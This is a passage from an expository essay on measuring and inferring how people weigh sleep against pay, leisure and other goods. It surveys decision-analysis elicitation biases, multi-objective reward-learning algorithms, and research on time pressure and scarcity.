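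Monat concludes that people have a stable idea of importance, so analysts should ask for the best and worst levels a person can realistically imagine and score all options on that fixed scale. For sleep, the scale might run from four hours to nine, whichever jobs are on offer. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, also thought that people have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change their weights when the list of options changes.

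This is a sensible idea, but the evidence for it is mixed. Von Nitzsch and Weber's *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* tested weights based on people's own intuitive ranges and didn't find them better than weights based on ranges the researchers had set. A person who says sleep is important may not have a particular number of hours in mind.

Swing weighting also tends to make the weights of different attributes too equal, a bias that Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021) studied in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*. In the job example, a respondent who should say 60 but says 80 raises the value of the sleep from $36,000 to $48,000.

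Trade-off questions can also bias the weights they are used to measure. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people to compare apartments that differed in three attributes. The weights shifted depending on whether the researchers built the questions around the attribute each person cared about most or least. Using both kinds of question reduced the shift. An observer asking about sleep might likewise ask some questions in terms of pay and others in terms of something less important, such as commute length.

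### Choosing and matching

There are two obvious ways to ask about the jobs without mentioning weights. One is to describe both completely and ask which the person would choose. The other, called matching, is to leave out the six-hour job's pay and ask what it would have to be to make that job exactly as good as the other.

A person with stable preferences who fills in $116,000 should choose the six-hour job when it pays $140,000 and refuse it when it pays $100,000. In 1988, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic found that people often aren't this consistent. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes one of their studies, in which people compared two programs for cleaning up a polluted beach. Of 104 people who had to choose, 48% picked the program that did better on pollution, presumably the more important attribute. Of 170 people who filled in a blank instead, only 12%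 gave an answer that favored that program.

Noise could explain part of such a gap. Suppose 80% of people prefer one of two jobs. If each person has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer, 74% will appear to prefer it. If a harder question raises that chance to 40%, only 56% will. Two methods can therefore give different results even when nobody's preferences have changed. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) develops formal tests of whether stable preferences and symmetric noise can explain differences between choices and valuations. But such simple noise can't plausibly explain the beach study. To get from 12% to 48%, people making the choice would have to answer wrongly at least 47% of the time, almost as often as if they chose at random.

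The usual explanation is that people who have to choose look for a reason, such as one option being better on what matters most, while filling in a blank makes them think about amounts. Fischer and Hawkins's *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* found the same pattern more generally. The most important attribute counted most in choices and in judgments of how strongly people preferred an option, less in ratings, and least in matching and when people put a money value on each option.

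So we might expect someone who considers health more important than money to write down $116,000 and then turn down the six-hour job at $125,000. An observer who saw only the first answer would infer a lower weight on sleep than one who saw only the second.

*In search of a preferred preference elicitation method* (Attema and Brouwer, 2013) found that people's answers to choice tasks were more consistent with each other than their answers to matching tasks. That is a point in favor of choice tasks, though people following a rule of thumb such as "always put health first" would also answer very consistently. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), which attributes many disagreements between methods to how hard the trade-offs are, says the right method depends on the researcher's purpose. To predict which job someone will take, we would use choice tasks. To work out how much extra pay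 would make up for a night shift, matching fits the question more closely, though it would be wise to check the result with a choice task.

### Choosing the job that makes you less happy

Benjamin and colleagues presented up to ten decisions each to 2,699 people, asking which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. The respondents were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults reached by telephone, and 633 students at Cornell University. Across all the decisions, people chose the option they predicted would give them greater well-being 83% of the time.

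On the two jobs, these were the results for people who answered both questions:

| | Denver patients | National sample | Cornell students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happier with more sleep, would choose it | 58% | 74% | 29% |
| Happier with more pay, would choose it | 29% | 18% | 46% |
| Happier with more sleep, would choose more pay | 12% | 7% | 23% |
| Happier with more pay, would choose more sleep | 1% | 1% | 1% |

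The figures for the students leave out the 8% who expected no difference in happiness.

69% of the students would take the better-paid job, compared with 25% of the national sample. Each choice gives only a bound on the value of sleep. A student who takes the better-paid job values what they give up at less than $60,000 a year, or $160 per hour of sleep, and could value it at almost nothing. They also give up more than sleep, because in the full wording in Benjamin and colleagues' appendix, the better-paid job starts at "unusual hours". Some people may have turned it down because they didn't want to miss dinner with their families.

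The third row of the table is interesting because nearly all the disagreements involved choosing the money. If people had just misread a question now and then, we would expect mistakes in both directions. The disagreements leaned towards money in all seven decisions that set it against something else, including friends, a shorter commute and a family gathering. Asking one person both questions seems to exaggerate the difference, since they may assume that two questions call for different answers. When separate groups answered the questions, the average gap across comparable decisions was 7.4 percentage points, compared with 10.8 when the same people answered both.

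To find out what else people cared about, Benjamin and colleagues asked the students to compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. Predicted happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in choices, and adding the other eleven aspects raised this only to 41%. Happiness was by far the best single predictor. A one-point rise in predicted happiness on a seven-point scale went with a 0.46-point rise in the strength of the choice, compared with 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and the family's happiness, and 0.06 for social status.

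These figures resemble weights, but they depend on people using the purpose and happiness scales in the same way. They also changed with the order of the questions, and aspects earlier in the list had larger effects.

In the choice between the two jobs, purpose had the largest effect after happiness, at 0.17, followed by physical comfort and the family's happiness. Health made no detectable difference, perhaps because the students had already counted it when they predicted their happiness. Health did matter in a question about whether to stay up another hour with friends or go to bed. In that question, 79% would stay up, including 17% who thought going to bed would make them happier.

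### Why this need not be a mistake

Some psychologists would call these people mistaken. Christopher Hsee and colleagues have argued that when making decisions, people focus too much on things they can count, such as a salary, and too little on how they will feel. The tendency to favour money fits this theory well.

But under the theory, choosing less happiness is an error only if happiness is all the person wants. Someone who takes the night job to pay for a daughter's college may correctly predict that they will be tired and less happy for years. They have given up some happiness for something else they value, and better information wouldn't change their mind. If people value several things, we should expect them to make such choices sometimes.

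Most of the students saw it this way too. Only 7% said that any such disagreement in their answers was a mistake, and 23% thought they would regret one. Many wrote that they had weighed their own happiness against that of family and friends, or short-lived happiness against a career. The 7% is probably too low, because people don't like to call their own answers mistakes, and students who go to bed late do report a good deal of regret. But many mistakes would have to have gone unreported for the true share to be a majority.

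Benjamin and colleagues asked many of the respondents which option they would want themselves to choose. This is a better check for self-control problems, and it comes close to asking for considered weights. In 28% of cases, the answer differed from what people thought they would actually choose. Aspects of life other than happiness still helped to explain the answers when the researchers left these cases out, or when they used the choice people wanted to make instead of the one they expected to make. So weak self-control doesn't account for the main result.

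Anyone trying to infer values from behavior should worry more about the 28% than about the 17% of cases in which choice and happiness disagreed. People can have good reasons to choose something that makes them less happy, but it is harder to think of good reasons to choose something they wish they wouldn't. Some of the 28% must be careless answers, though.

### What people would pay for sleep

Other researchers have asked people directly how much money sleep is worth to them. *Sleep value and sleep resilience are important dimensions of sleep health*, by Sherriff, Ward and colleagues, describes several new questionnaires, including the Monetary Sleep Value Questionnaire. The related *Sleep Resilience and Variance in Sleep Valuation (SRVIV) Study Dataset* (2024) covers 455 American adults. The version of the questionnaire presented at the SLEEP 2026 conference separates what people would pay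 to get more sleep from the compensation they would demand to lose some.

These two amounts should differ even for a consistent person. Suppose someone's utility is the logarithm of pay plus 1.665 times the logarithm of sleep. With $80,000 a year and 7.5 hours of sleep, they would demand $36,000 to drop to six hours. With $80,000 and six hours, they would pay about $24,800 to get 7.5. The first amount is larger because the person starts out better off, and because paying for sleep leaves them with less money. If a real person demanded $36,000 but would pay only $5,000, this formula couldn't explain the gap, and we might suspect that they feel losses more keenly than gains or resent paying for sleep.

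A single figure for either amount also hides how much it changes during the day. In *Temporal Dynamics of Sleep Value*, Pattillo (2026) asked 90 undergraduates how much they would pay for sleep, as part of an hourly survey over 24 hours. The average offer was lowest at 5 p.m. ($3.94) and highest at 2 a.m. ($24.28). Students offered more when they wanted to sleep, and less when they wanted or planned to stay awake. Their answers to the earlier questionnaire about compensation for lost sleep, their usual sleep quality, and how much they valued community and belonging also helped predict their offers. So the offers reflect lasting differences between people as well as how they feel at the time.

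The sixfold difference between the afternoon and the night can arise without a change in the students' values, because sleep at 2 a.m. is a different good from a nap at 5 p.m., when most people aren't tired and have other things to do. The averages may also cover different students at different times, if those who were asleep at 2 a.m. didn't answer.

The rise towards midnight doesn't necessarily contradict present bias, which should make sleep less attractive as bedtime approaches. A student can be willing to pay $24 for sleep and still open another video, just as a smoker can pay for a course to help them quit and then smoke on the way home. Pattillo's finding that plans to stay awake went with lower offers is hard to interpret for the same reason. Some students may have stayed up because they didn't value sleep much that night, while others may have named a low price because they had already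 decided to stay up. An observer would need to know what the students did next.

### What a question adds to a diary

An observer can ask people about any trade-off, including those that never come up in their lives and so never appear in their diaries. For example, the observer could ask a parent whose baby wakes at four what they would give up for a seventh hour of sleep. A single question might also distinguish present bias from a considered choice, even when the two lead to identical diaries.

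The two people from earlier both sleep six hours, but one is content with this and the other has a present bias of b = 0.7. Suppose we ask both, at noon, whether they would permanently give up 20 minutes of their evenings for 15 more minutes of sleep. Under the logarithmic formula without floors, the contented person should say no, because they trade evening time for sleep only about one for one. The other person should say yes, because their considered weights make the last minute of sleep worth 1.43 minutes of the evening.

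This works only if people answer from their considered weights, which they may not do when the question is hypothetical and they don't have to live with the answer. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but note that self-reports may be more informative than real choices where temptation, social pressure or bargaining within a family distorts what people do. All three can affect when a household goes to bed. But someone who believes that short nights do no harm will also answer the survey on that basis. Some people may also have no settled answer, because they have never compared these goods or can't compare them.

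Errors in importance ratings can be larger than the bias an observer is trying to detect. A present bias of 0.7 changes the exchange rate between sleep and the evening by a factor of 1.43. In the job example, failing to adjust to a smaller pay range changed the value of sleep by a factor of 3, and adjusting halfway still left it wrong by a factor of 2. An observer who derives weights from these ratings could mistake an artifact of the questionnaire for a bias in the person, or miss a real bias. It is safer to ask people to trade minutes of sleep against minutes of something else, vary the amounts, and offer the same person the same trades at noon and at eleven at night. A fault in the wording should affect both sets of answers about equally, so a difference between them would be better evidence of present bias than either set alone.

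## Reward learning with several objectives

Decision analysts ask people for their weights, but machine-learning researchers more often try to infer them from behavior or from which of two plans a person prefers. The aim is for a computer to use the weights to plan on the person's behalf. Most of the inference methods add up a plan's weighted scores on each objective. Under that rule, a single choice can narrow the weights to a fairly small range, but the rule can't represent some ordinary people's preferences.

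### Plans with more than one score

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error and receives one number, the reward, after each step. To represent several values, researchers replace that number with a vector, a list with one entry for each objective. An hour in bed might score 1 for rest and 0 for achievement, while an hour of overtime might score −0.5 for rest and 1 for achievement. Adding these vectors across all the steps in a plan gives its total for each objective.

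Suppose three plans for next week score (8, 3), (6, 6) and (2, 9) on rest and achievement. No plan beats another on both. A plan scoring (5, 5) would be worse than (6, 6) on both, so someone who cares only about these two things has no reason to pick it. The Pareto front is the set of plans that can't be improved on one objective without a loss on another.

To choose a plan from the front, a program needs a scalarization, a rule that turns the scores into one number. The usual rule is a weighted sum. With a weight of w on rest:

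value = w × rest + (1 − w) × achievement

The middle plan is worth 6 whatever w is. The first is worth 3 + 5w, which is more than 6 if w is above 0.60. The last is worth 9 − 7w, which is more than 6 if w is below 0.43. So if someone picks the middle plan because it has the highest value, their weight on rest is between 0.43 and 0.60, which means a point of rest is worth between 0.75 and 1.5 points of achievement to them.

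More options narrow the range. If the person had also turned down (7, 5), w could be at most 0.50. But the range is accurate only if the scores are. If the first plan should have scored 7 for rest instead of 8, the upper limit on w would be 0.75 instead of 0.60.

### A person who wants balance

Now suppose the plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The balanced plan is on the Pareto front, because neither of the others beats it on both objectives. The first two are worth 10w and 10 − 10w, and the larger of these is always at least 5. The balanced plan is always worth 4, so it is not the best plan under any weights.

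An algorithm that allows for noisy choices can still fit a model to such a person's choices. If it uses the logit rule, the best fit for someone who picks (4, 4) every week is completely random choice, with a probability of one third for each plan. The model would therefore make a very consistent person look as if they had no preferences.

Other rules easily explain the choice. Someone who judges each plan by its lowest score would compare 0, 0 and 4, and pick the balanced plan. They would also pick (6, 6) from the first set, so the range of 0.43 to 0.60 is meaningful only if the person adds up weighted scores.

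Rescaling the scores can also solve the problem. If we replace each score with the logarithm of one plus the score, a weighted sum selects (4, 4) for any weight on rest between 0.33 and 0.67. The logarithmic formula for dividing the day favors balance for the same reason. But an algorithm that receives the wrong scale can't compensate by adjusting the weights.

In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) explain that a Pareto front can have dents, and that weighted sums reach only the plans on its outer edge, which they call the convex coverage set. The plan scoring (4, 4) is in a dent, so no weighted sum reaches it.

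Someone who could alternate between the two extreme plans would average (5, 5), which beats the balanced plan's (4, 4) on both objectives. The balanced plan is therefore a mistake for such a person if they care only about long-run averages. But people usually can't take a job offer every other week, and many would rather have some rest every week than a great deal every second week.

### Learning weights from noisy comparisons

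Earlier work on several objectives mostly took the objectives as given and inferred their weights, as in the cancer-therapy example of inverse optimization. Yang and colleagues trained one neural network to find the best plan for any weights, then used it to search for the hidden weights in a new task. In one of their tasks, users of a virtual assistant differ in how much they value brief answers. However, the program received the total reward for each attempt, which someone observing a person's sleep can't see.

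Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, use comparisons instead. A person sees two plans and says which is better, with some noise:

log-odds of choosing A over B = rationality × weighted sum of the differences in score

Suppose someone chooses (6, 6) over (8, 3) 62% of the time, and over (2, 9) equally often. Both log-odds are about 0.5. If w is the weight on the first objective and 1 − w is the weight on the second, the first comparison gives rationality × (3 − 5w) = 0.5, and the second gives rationality × (7w − 3) = 0.5. The only solution is a weight of 0.5 and a rationality of 1.

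The two comparisons are enough because they offer different trades, 2 points of rest for 3 of achievement in one and 4 for 3 in the other. Cherukuri and Lala's proof requires this variety, which minute-for-minute trades at bedtime don't provide. If the scores were hours, every comparison would reveal the same product of the rationality and the difference between the two weights, and observing more nights wouldn't separate those two factors.

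The algorithm has four steps:

1. For each pair of plans that the person compared, calculate the difference in score on every objective.
2. Find the weights that best predict the answers, using logistic regression. Repeat this on random subsets of the data to get a range of plausible weights.
3. Draw many sets of weights from that range and calculate the best plan for each.
4. Discard any plan that another one beats, and keep the rest as the estimated Pareto front.

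According to their analysis, halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons. The number of weight sets to try in the third step grows much faster. Making the search ten times finer takes about ten times as many sets with two objectives and a thousand times as many with four.

The algorithm learns the weights, but its first step requires each plan's scores as input, even though the paper describes its goal as recovering an unknown vector of rewards. To apply the algorithm to sleep, an observer would first have to decide how much rest, health and company each possible evening provides.

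Cherukuri and Lala tested the method on a simulated thermostat with three temperatures and three actions: heat, cool or do nothing. The simulated user put a weight of 0.3 on saving energy and 0.7 on comfort. Over 20 runs, the average estimates were 0.232 and 0.768. These small errors in the weights considerably change the exchange rate between the two goals. A point of comfort was worth 2.3 points of energy saving to the simulated user, but 3.3 according to the estimates.

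Ordinary logistic regression recovered the weights almost as well. Its errors in the two weights added up to 0.139 on average, compared with 0.136 for the new method. The new method's main advantage is that it produces several plans to choose from instead of one. It also worked on a thermostat problem that included air quality and on a grid with three objectives.

All the preferences came from simulated users, who added up weighted scores exactly as the algorithm assumes. Cherukuri and Lala acknowledge that real preferences may not work like this. Some people rank their values strictly. A parent, for instance, might refuse to leave a child unattended in exchange for any amount of sleep.

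### Letting people say they can't compare

Someone asked to choose between two plans that score (8, 3) and (2, 9) on two objectives may reasonably answer that they can't. Researchers usually discard such answers as errors. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) treat them as evidence of a conflict between objectives. Their method allows four answers: the first plan is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they can't be compared. They cite experiments in which people allowed to put off a decision chose more consistently than people who had to decide.

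In their model, each answer gets a score, and a higher score makes the answer more likely:

- first plan better: half the sum of the differences
- second plan better: minus half the sum
- equally good: a constant, α
- can't compare: γ × spread of the differences, plus a constant, β

The spread is large when one plan is much better on one objective and much worse on another. The logit rule turns the scores into probabilities. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the model predicts:

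| Plans compared | First better | Second better | Equally good | Can't compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 3) and (2, 9) | 1% | 1% | 4% | 94% |
| (8, 3) and (6, 6) | 6% | 15% | 25% | 54% |
| (6, 6) and (3, 2) | 89% | under 1% | 7% | 4% |

The model includes the weights in the scores, so someone who cares twice as much about rest has rest scores that are twice as large. Unlike Cherukuri and Lala's method, this one has to learn the scores, though the researchers must specify the number of objectives.

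The answers depend only on the sum and spread of the differences. With two objectives, these are nearly enough to work out the differences themselves. If the differences add up to 1 and are 5 apart, they must be 3 and −2, although the observer can't tell which belongs to rest and which to achievement. The observer also can't measure γ separately from the spread, so someone with a mild conflict who readily says "I can't compare these" may answer exactly like someone with a severe conflict who rarely says so.

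With three objectives, such as rest, achievement and company, the observer needs three numbers but still gets only two. Differences of (7, 0, −7) and (5, 3, −8) have the same sum and the same spread, so they produce the same answers. Drago and colleagues prove that infinitely many sets of rewards, each a rotation of the true one, give the same probabilities for every possible comparison.

These rotations don't change the total of the objectives, so a program can still find the plan with the highest total, but it can't work out how much each objective contributed. It might correctly recommend a quiet evening at home without being able to tell whether the person wanted rest or company. With three objectives, the method can also find plans on or close to the true Pareto front. Drago and colleagues call their guarantees "vacuous" beyond three objectives, and any realistic list of what competes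 with sleep would probably be longer than that.

They illustrated this on a five-by-five grid with 5,000 comparisons by a simulated expert who follows their model. With two objectives, reaching a target square and staying in the top row, the method recovered the reward for the first almost exactly and the right pattern of rewards for the second. When they added a third objective, avoiding obstacles, part of the penalty for obstacles appeared in the other two objectives, and the top-row objective gained a false reward at the target.

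This approach only partly helps the person who wants balance. The model's most likely answer for (4, 4) and (10, 0) is that they can't be compared, so the person no longer looks random. But Drago and colleagues still choose plans using weighted sums of the learned rewards, so their method would never recommend (4, 4) here.

### Asking about one value at a time

Researchers can avoid the rotation problem by asking about each objective separately. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) ask people which of two plans better serves each value and which they prefer overall. Their method uses the answers about each value to learn rewards that everyone shares, assuming that people roughly agree about what serves safety or comfort. It then uses the overall preferences to sort people into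 groups, each with its own weights.

Researchers tested the method on simulated firefighters, who weighed professional practice against saving lives at any cost, and on simulated cars, which weighed achievement, safety and comfort. It reproduced 97% of the firefighters' overall preferences and 91% of the cars'. However, the 28 cars had 14 different sets of weights, and the method found only four to six groups. It could therefore predict most choices while assigning many individuals the wrong weights.

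Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prefer comparisons between options over records of behavior because rewards learned from behavior may only separate the best option from the rest. A sleep diary has this weakness because it records how a person spent the evening, but not whether they would have preferred one rejected option, such as a concert, to another, such as overtime.

Other methods do not infer the weights from people's choices. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tell people which weights to use when comparing two plans. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, learn a separate reward from each of several teachers, so a robotics expert can judge the stability of a grip while someone else judges whether the robot finished the task. The program then offers plans for many compromises between these rewards. If this method were applied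 to sleep, a doctor could judge which week was healthier and a friend which was more sociable, but neither judgment would show how the sleeper weighs health against company.

### Separating shared limits from individual priorities

All these methods assume that the person could have chosen any of the plans. An observer who sees only behavior must also work out which plans were possible. According to *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), earlier methods for inferring limits assumed that the observer already knew the demonstrators' rewards. These methods also tended to infer too many limits. Kim, Swamy and colleagues point out in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) that an algorithm can explain behavior by forbidding everything the demonstrator didn't do. They reduced this problem by using demonstrations of different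 tasks, which cover more of the possibilities.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, instead learn from people with different priorities. Their method, MOCI, assumes that everyone faces the same limits and that each person belongs to one of several types, each with its own weights. The observer sees everyone's paths but doesn't know each person's type. A path that breaks a limit has zero probability. The remaining paths follow the logit rule, where a path's value is the weighted sum of what it offers.

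The algorithm starts with rough guesses for the weights and no limits, then repeats these steps until the results settle:

1. For each path, calculate the probability that each type produced it.
2. Adjust each type's weights. If the people who probably belong to a type cross more grass than the model predicts, raise that type's weight on grass.
3. List the places that nobody visited. For each one, calculate how much more likely the observed paths would be if it were forbidden.
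4. Forbid the place that helps most. Continue until the next one would help by less than a set threshold.

Forbidding a place that no observed path visits makes the observed paths more likely, because the model no longer assigns probability to paths that go there. With a single type, the average gain in log-likelihood per path is −ln(1 − p), where p is the share of paths that the model predicted would visit the place. The algorithm infers a limit if this gain exceeds a threshold, and otherwise attributes the absence to preference. A threshold of 0.05 requires p to be more than about 5%, and a threshold of 0.5 requires more than 39%.

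The main test used a small grid with grass, rocks and impassable water. Ten simulated paths came from a type that prefers grass and ten from a type that prefers rocks. MOCI learned that each type preferred its own terrain and correctly marked the water as forbidden. It also marked as forbidden some ordinary squares that none of the paths visited.

On a grid of 25 squares, the method's average squared error in estimating the limits was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. If each square is either forbidden or allowed, that is about 0.7 wrong squares per run, compared with about six and nine.

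But separating the two types contributed little to this improvement. The researchers also ran MOCI 50 times on the assumption that all the paths came from one type:

| | One type assumed | Two types assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Error about the limits | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Share of real limits found | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Share of inferred limits that were real | 85.7% | 86.9% |

These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Learning what each type wants still requires assuming that there are two types, but on this grid that assumption was hardly needed to find the water.

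### What this could add for sleep

Suppose two parents have a baby who sleeps from 10 p.m. to 4:30 a.m., so neither parent can sleep more than six and a half hours. Each works ten hours a day, which leaves 14 for sleep and everything else. Under the logarithmic formula, one parent weights sleep and other time 3 to 4 and wants six hours of sleep, while the other weights them 4 to 3 and wants eight hours but gets six and a half.

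An observer who sees only the second parent's hours would infer a ratio of 6.5 to 7.5, or 0.87, when the true ratio is 1.33. Comparing the parents can help if their other choices also reveal their priorities. The second parent might nap at every opportunity and turn down evenings out. Weights that explain those choices would also predict seven- and eight-hour nights. If neither parent ever sleeps that long, a shared limit explains both diaries better than a low weight on sleep does. The second parent's nights then show only that the ratio is at least 0.87.

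This inference assumes that the demonstrators are near-optimal, meaning that they usually choose well given their weights and limits. The simulated demonstrators in the MOCI test were near-optimal by design. Real people may share a bias, which the methods for biased demonstrators allow for. If everyone in a group stays up too late and never gets an eight-hour night, the algorithm may infer that such nights are impossible and plan around the bad habit as if it were a fixed constraint, such as a work shift.

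Pooling the wrong people causes the opposite mistake. MOCI looks for limits only in places that nobody visited, so if a childless colleague slept eight hours on just one night, the limit would be ruled out for everyone. The parents' short nights would then count as evidence that they care little about sleep. One night when the baby slept until seven would have the same effect. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues note that their method handles only absolute limits and that the researcher must choose the number of types in advance.

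The method is most promising for people who have similar limits on their time, such as a shared rota, school run or baby, but want different things. An observer would need to identify such a group before starting, which already requires knowing a good deal about people's limits.

### Tests on real schedules

None of the three main methods was tested on data about how people actually spend their time. Cherukuri and Lala tested theirs on simulated thermostats and a grid, and the four-answer method and MOCI were also tested on grids.

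Other researchers have used real schedules. In *XChoice*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) used inverse optimization to fit logarithmic weights for work, leisure, sleep and other time to 4,307 American diaries, assuming that everyone divided their 24 hours optimally. *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning* (2025) uses a survey of 35,714 people in Singapore and divides each person's day into 96 quarter-hours.

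Such data could provide a much harder test than a grid. But *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of this research, warns that a model can predict the next activity well and still get the division of time wrong, or learn rewards that don't carry over to new circumstances. A better test would be whether weights learned from people's ordinary weeks predict how much they sleep after their work shift changes or their baby starts sleeping through the night. The Singapore survey can't provide this test because it recorded only one day per person.

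## Whether there is a fixed set of weights to find

Weights learned from someone's ordinary weeks can predict how they will sleep on a new shift only if the weights stay the same. But people choose differently when they are short of time, money or sleep. Some philosophers also doubt that a person always has an exchange rate between two goods before choosing between them. If they are right, the six-hour night may not reflect any weights the person already had.

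### Choosing in a hurry

A manager who phones about an extra shift and wants an immediate answer leaves little time to weigh the options. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) reports an experiment on how people decide under time pressure. Sixteen students at Duke University repeatedly chose one of four gambles. Each gamble had four possible outcomes, with the same probabilities across gambles but different payoffs, up to $9.99. These numbers were hidden behind twenty boxes on a screen, which the students opened one at a time with a mouse. They had 15 seconds for half of the decisions and unlimited time for the rest.

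Without a time limit, students opened boxes 35 times per decision, many of them more than once. With 15 seconds, they opened boxes 17 times and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They spent slightly more of their time on the most likely outcome (40% instead of 37%) and seemed more inclined to compare the gambles on one outcome at a time than to judge each gamble as a whole. Ten other students, who had 25 seconds, also sped up but didn't change their method. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first work faster, then leave information out, and switch methods only when that isn't enough.

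The probabilities in these gambles play the same role as weights on values, so a similar shortcut could mislead someone observing choices about sleep. A person might put a weight of 0.4 on pay, 0.35 on sleep and 0.25 on friends. Accepting an extra shift scores 1 on pay and 0 on the other two, while refusing it scores 0 on pay and 1 on the other two. If they consider everything, they refuse the shift, by 0.6 to 0.4. If the offer comes by phone and they have time to consider only what matters most, they accept. An observer who assumed a weighted sum would infer from the phone call that the weight on pay was above 0.5. If the same person then refused an identical shift offered by email, the observer would have to conclude that the weights had changed.

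The shortcut isn't necessarily a mistake. In Payne and colleagues' computer simulations, several simple rules beat the full weighted sum when time was short, because they had got further by the time it ran out. One, elimination by aspects, starts with the most important attribute, drops every option that falls below a cutoff on it, and moves on to the next. The students' hurried choices were clearly worse than their unhurried ones in the first half of the session, but about as good in the second.

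People can also spend too long deciding. *When time is money* reports experiments in which delay was costly. Participants had lower expected payoffs when their goal was accuracy than when it was to save effort. Planning an evening has the same problem, since the planning takes up part of the evening.

Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) go further in *Constructive consumer choice processes*, concluding that consumers often have no well-defined preferences and construct them while choosing, with a method that depends on the task. The gambles don't establish this, because everyone presumably wanted more money and the students only had to work out which gamble offered it. The time limit changed how they pursued a goal they already had. The method may matter more for someone who has never compared an evening with friends to an hour of sleep, because there may be no earlier preference against which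 to check the choice.

### Tasks that only look urgent

*The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) found in five experiments that people were more likely to choose a task that paid less when it seemed urgent, even without a real time limit. The experiments controlled for sensible reasons to do urgent things first, such as a quicker or more certain reward.

If one task pays more and is otherwise just as good, no positive weight on pay can explain choosing the other. An observer has to assume that the person either likes urgent tasks or is biased towards them, and the choices alone can't show which. At eleven at night, an email may seem to need an answer before midnight, while sleep will still be available in half an hour. Someone could therefore stay up late every night answering email without enjoying it or having a present bias.

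The effect may not be general enough for an observer to correct everyone's choices for it. In *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, people chose among tasks to maximize their points. Those who planned the order in advance did nearly as well as possible, while those who didn't tended to give too much priority to important tasks, not urgent ones.

### Whether scarcity makes choices more consistent

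A shortage might also improve the evidence. Shah, Shafir and Mullainathan (2015) argue in *Scarcity Frames Value* that people who are short of something think more about what else they could do with it. This gives them a steadier standard for judging what it is worth, so irrelevant details should affect them less.

One survey question asks people to imagine being on a beach and say how much they would pay for a beer that a friend will bring back. Some people read that the beer comes from a fancy hotel, and others read that it comes from a run-down grocery store. In a national sample of about 1,900 Americans, people with above-median incomes offered $1.34 more for the hotel's beer, although they would drink the same beer on the same beach. People with lower incomes offered only 50 cents more, a difference that could be due to chance. In another study, people with lower incomes more often said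 that their price would depend on what else they could buy with the money.

Shah and colleagues ran a similar experiment on time. They gave 74 people either 75 or 250 seconds for a trivia game, and afterwards asked how big a loss 10 seconds would feel. Before answering, players thought about either their time per round or their time for the whole game. This changed the answers of players with plenty of time, who rated the loss at 8.3 out of 11 when they thought about a round and 6.5 when they thought about the game. Players short of time rated it at 8.3 and 8.8, which weren't reliably different.

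If daily life worked like this, people with little slack would give steadier answers about what ten minutes of sleep is worth. But the result for time has not replicated well. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, repeated 20 studies of scarcity, including this one, and got significant results in only four. For the trivia game, they found a correlation of 0.09, compared with about 0.26 in the original. *Correction for O'Donnell et al., Empirical audit and review* (2022) gives a plausible range of −0.05 to 0.22, so the true effect could be zero or modest, but is probably smaller than the original suggested. The correction also notes that two of the 20 original results were not significant.

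The evidence about money is better. In three of the four successful replications, people thought about financial limits and then made a financial or consumer decision. *Scarcity improves economic valuations when cognitively salient* (2023) reports a preregistered experiment with 3,442 people, run during the COVID-19 pandemic, that used the questions about the beer and about traveling for a discount. Irrelevant details again tended to matter less to people with lower incomes, particularly when they were thinking about their money worries. A person who is short of time but never thinks about it might therefore be no more consistent than anyone else.

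Scarcity doesn't remove every inconsistency. Shah and colleagues found that an arbitrary starting number affected what people would pay to about the same extent whatever their income. So if an observer asks a busy parent, "Would you give up more or less than $50 for another hour of sleep?", the answer may still depend on the $50.

### A shortage mistaken for a state of mind

An observer can easily mistake a limit for a change in how someone thinks, as an earlier experiment on scarcity illustrates. In a 2012 study by the same three researchers, people shot blueberries at seven targets on each level of a computer game. "Poor" players had three shots per level and "rich" players had 15. The poor players spent longer aiming and earned 2.31 points per shot, compared with 1.67 for the rich players. The researchers concluded that scarcity had made the poor players focus.

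tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026), in *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, found a simpler explanation. Targets disappeared when hit, so later shots on a level earned less, and only the rich had later shots. On the first three shots of each level, the poor did no better than the rich. The original experiment was too small to show that the two groups were equally good, but a much larger replication from 2019 found practically no difference between them.

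The poor also borrowed more shots from future levels, giving up two later shots for each one. They kept running out, so they faced the decision to borrow on 45% of levels, while the rich faced it on only 2%. Given the choice, the poor declined 31% of the time and the rich never did. This suggests that the poor were, if anything, more cautious borrowers, although the original researchers took their extra borrowing as a sign that scarcity makes people neglect the future.

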